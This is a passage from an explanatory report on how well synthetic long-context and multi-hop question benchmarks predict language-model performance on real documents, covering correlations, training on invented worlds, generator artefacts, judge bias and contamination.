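Yun and colleagues tested the same ten models on CRiT-QA and on three Wikipedia datasets. The table includes the correlations calculated from their published exact-match scores.

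| Synthetic test | Compared with | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELMET's synthetic tasks | HELMET's practical tasks | 35 | No task averages above 0.8 |
| LongBioBench | HELMET | 12 | 0.85 |
| Five tests by Xiao and colleagues | Average of three real-document benchmarks | 11 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| CRiT-QA | MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, separately | 10 | 0.92, 0.94 and 0.95 |
| REALHOP-LongBench, open answer | Its LongBench v2 source questions | 16 | 0.58 |
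| REALHOP-LongBench, multiple choice | Its LongBench v2 source questions | 16 | 0.25 |

These figures depend heavily on which models were tested. The ten in the CRiT-QA comparison range from small open models to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost any reasonable test would rank the small ones last. Among the six commercial models alone, the correlation with MuSiQue falls from 0.92 to 0.60. CRiT-QA also reuses MuSiQue's questions, which should raise the correlation.

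Model size has a similar effect in the study by Xiao and colleagues. In the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, the retrieval score rose with each increase in size, and larger models tend to do better on real documents too. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, or the test with a correlation of 0.17 would have correlated more strongly.

The low REALHOP-LongBench figures could easily have been higher with a different set of models. Leaving out Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5, the two models that dropped furthest, raises the open-answer correlation from 0.58 to 0.89. Excluding them is selective, but it shows how much two models out of 16 can affect the result. Overall, a hard synthetic test can probably separate weak models from strong ones on real text, but there is much less evidence that it can rank a few leading models correctly.

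### Training on invented worlds

If invented and real text require the same skill, training on one should help with the other. Kabra and colleagues tested this with four training sets of 10,000 questions each: PhantomWiki questions, arithmetic word problems, questions about how two people in a family tree are related, and puzzles about who is lying. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each question repeatedly and training makes it more likely to repeat attempts that earn a reward, in this case for a correct final answer.

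They then tested the models on 500 questions from each of five datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, the real-name version of SynthWorlds, and CofCA, which replaces the facts in older datasets with false ones. Small models improved on all five. PhantomWiki training raised the F1 of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, by 56% to 131%.

Those percentages look large partly because the model started low. Its F1 on MuSiQue was 14, so even a 131% gain would raise it to only about 32. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B, almost three times the size, scored 34. On HotpotQA, a gain of at least 56% would raise the smaller model's score from 36 to 56 or more, close to the larger model's 59.

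The models might have learned only how to format their answers. To check, Kabra and colleagues trained the models again with a reward only for putting the answer between the required tags. This raised the HotpotQA F1 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 2 to 43, so much of that model's improvement could be due to format. The F1 of Qwen3-0.6B rose only from 36 to 38, so format explains very little of its improvement.

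Kabra and colleagues describe the skill the models learned as composing knowledge, and found that the models' written reasoning on MuSiQue contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on. But training on arithmetic problems, which have no passages to search, also raised Qwen3-0.6B's HotpotQA score by 12 points. So the skill looks more like a general habit of working through a problem in steps than a specific ability to join facts in a text. Some of the gain on HotpotQA may also come from better use of that benchmark's shortcuts.

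A useful control would be to train a second model on one-hop PhantomWiki questions, with the same articles and answer format. If this model improved as much on real questions as the one trained on multi-hop questions, the extra hops would have contributed nothing to the improvement. Measuring the BNR before and after training would show whether the improved answers depended on more of the evidence.

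The same study shows that a synthetic score can rise without much benefit elsewhere. Some models trained on the arithmetic problems by imitating worked solutions and others by reinforcement learning.

| Model and training | Accuracy on new arithmetic problems | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 2.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, worked solutions | 77.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 47.9 |
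| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 13.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, worked solutions | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 66.6 |

The smaller model scored higher on the synthetic test after being trained to imitate solutions, but higher on HotpotQA after reinforcement learning. Anyone choosing between the two versions by the synthetic score would have picked the worse one for HotpotQA.

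The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B improved less consistently, although limited memory forced the researchers to use less effective training settings for them. Training on real questions also worked better than training on invented ones. However, Xiao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 synthetic examples, and its average over six long-text benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. At least one of those benchmarks is itself synthetic.

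Training on invented text can also make a model trust supplied documents too much. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports this effect when all the synthetic long-text questions in training relied on such documents. The text is always the best source about an invented world, but a search engine often returns pages that don't contain the answer, and the model then has to rely on knowledge from its training. The developers test for this problem by adding irrelevant documents to factual questions and checking whether accuracy falls.

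*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to change details in real documents so that a model can't answer from memory. Training on such documents raised accuracy on tasks about public documents from 9.0% to 14.1%. The edited documents keep most of their natural wording, but they may still contain shortcuts because nobody designed them to rule those out.

### Traces of the generator

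A synthetic test can also overstate ability because the program that writes it leaves recognisable patterns, such as a difference in style between the evidence and the text around it. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model on biographies placed among essays and among other biographies. Its score was 7.9% lower among other biographies on the simplest task, and up to 88.9% lower when it had to find many facts.

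The essays had no distractor biographies, however, so that comparison changes the distractors as well as the style. A fairer check would keep the same distractor biographies in both versions and change only the remaining text. Designers can also use MuSiQue's check, in which a model tries to identify the gold passages without seeing the question.

Templates create another pattern that a model can learn. If every job appears in a sentence like "The job of David is a farmer", the model can search for "The job of". LongBioBench includes a version with more varied wording and another in which people describe themselves in the first person. Testing a model on the same facts written with a second set of templates shows how much its score depends on the wording.

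Invented names can also reveal which sentences contain the evidence. In a real report about shipping, a sentence about an invented person, Ines Corvo, may be the only one with an unfamiliar name. Designers can test for this by putting invented names in some of the padding, or by renaming everything in the text as SynthWorlds does, and seeing whether accuracy falls. Dates can stand out in a similar way. Several models on LongBioBench retrieved birth dates more reliably than other attributes, so designers should report accuracy separately for each type of answer.

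Finally, the models that help make or grade a test may affect its scores. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt questions from FRAMES, DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the answers of three models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash came second with about 78%, behind Gemini 3.6 Flash with 86%, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but nobody can rule it out without a second judge. Regrading a sample with a judge from another model family would take little work and would show whether there was any. Exact matches don't need a judge.

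A model might also find text easier to read if a model from its own family wrote it. To test this, a designer can have two model families each write half the texts, then check whether each family's models score higher on the half their family wrote.

### What regenerating a test cures

Generating new worlds solves the problem of leaked answers. If an old version of the lighthouse text ends up in a model's training data, knowing the name "Dov Marchetti" won't help the model with a new version that has different people and colleges.

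Generating new problems doesn't prevent inflated scores if a model has trained on other problems from the same generator. The arithmetic problems in the table above were new to the models, but the same program had written them and the training set. Training Qwen3-0.6B to imitate solutions raised its score on those new problems from 2% to 77%, but raised its HotpotQA score by only four points. A developer could use a public generator to raise a model's score on every future version in the same way.

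If a template is ambiguous, or the gold facts always come before the distractors, every regenerated version of the benchmark will have the same problem. When a language model writes the text, each version can also contain new errors, so people need to check a sample of each one. Versions may also differ in difficulty by chance, so researchers should compare models on the same version, or on enough versions for the differences to average out.

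To detect whether a model was trained on the benchmark's generator, a designer can keep a second generator private, with different templates, relations and evidence positions but the same hop counts and text lengths. Comparing the public and private scores of models that were not trained on the public generator's output shows how much harder or easier the private test is. If another model's score drops much more than theirs, it has probably learned the public generator's patterns.
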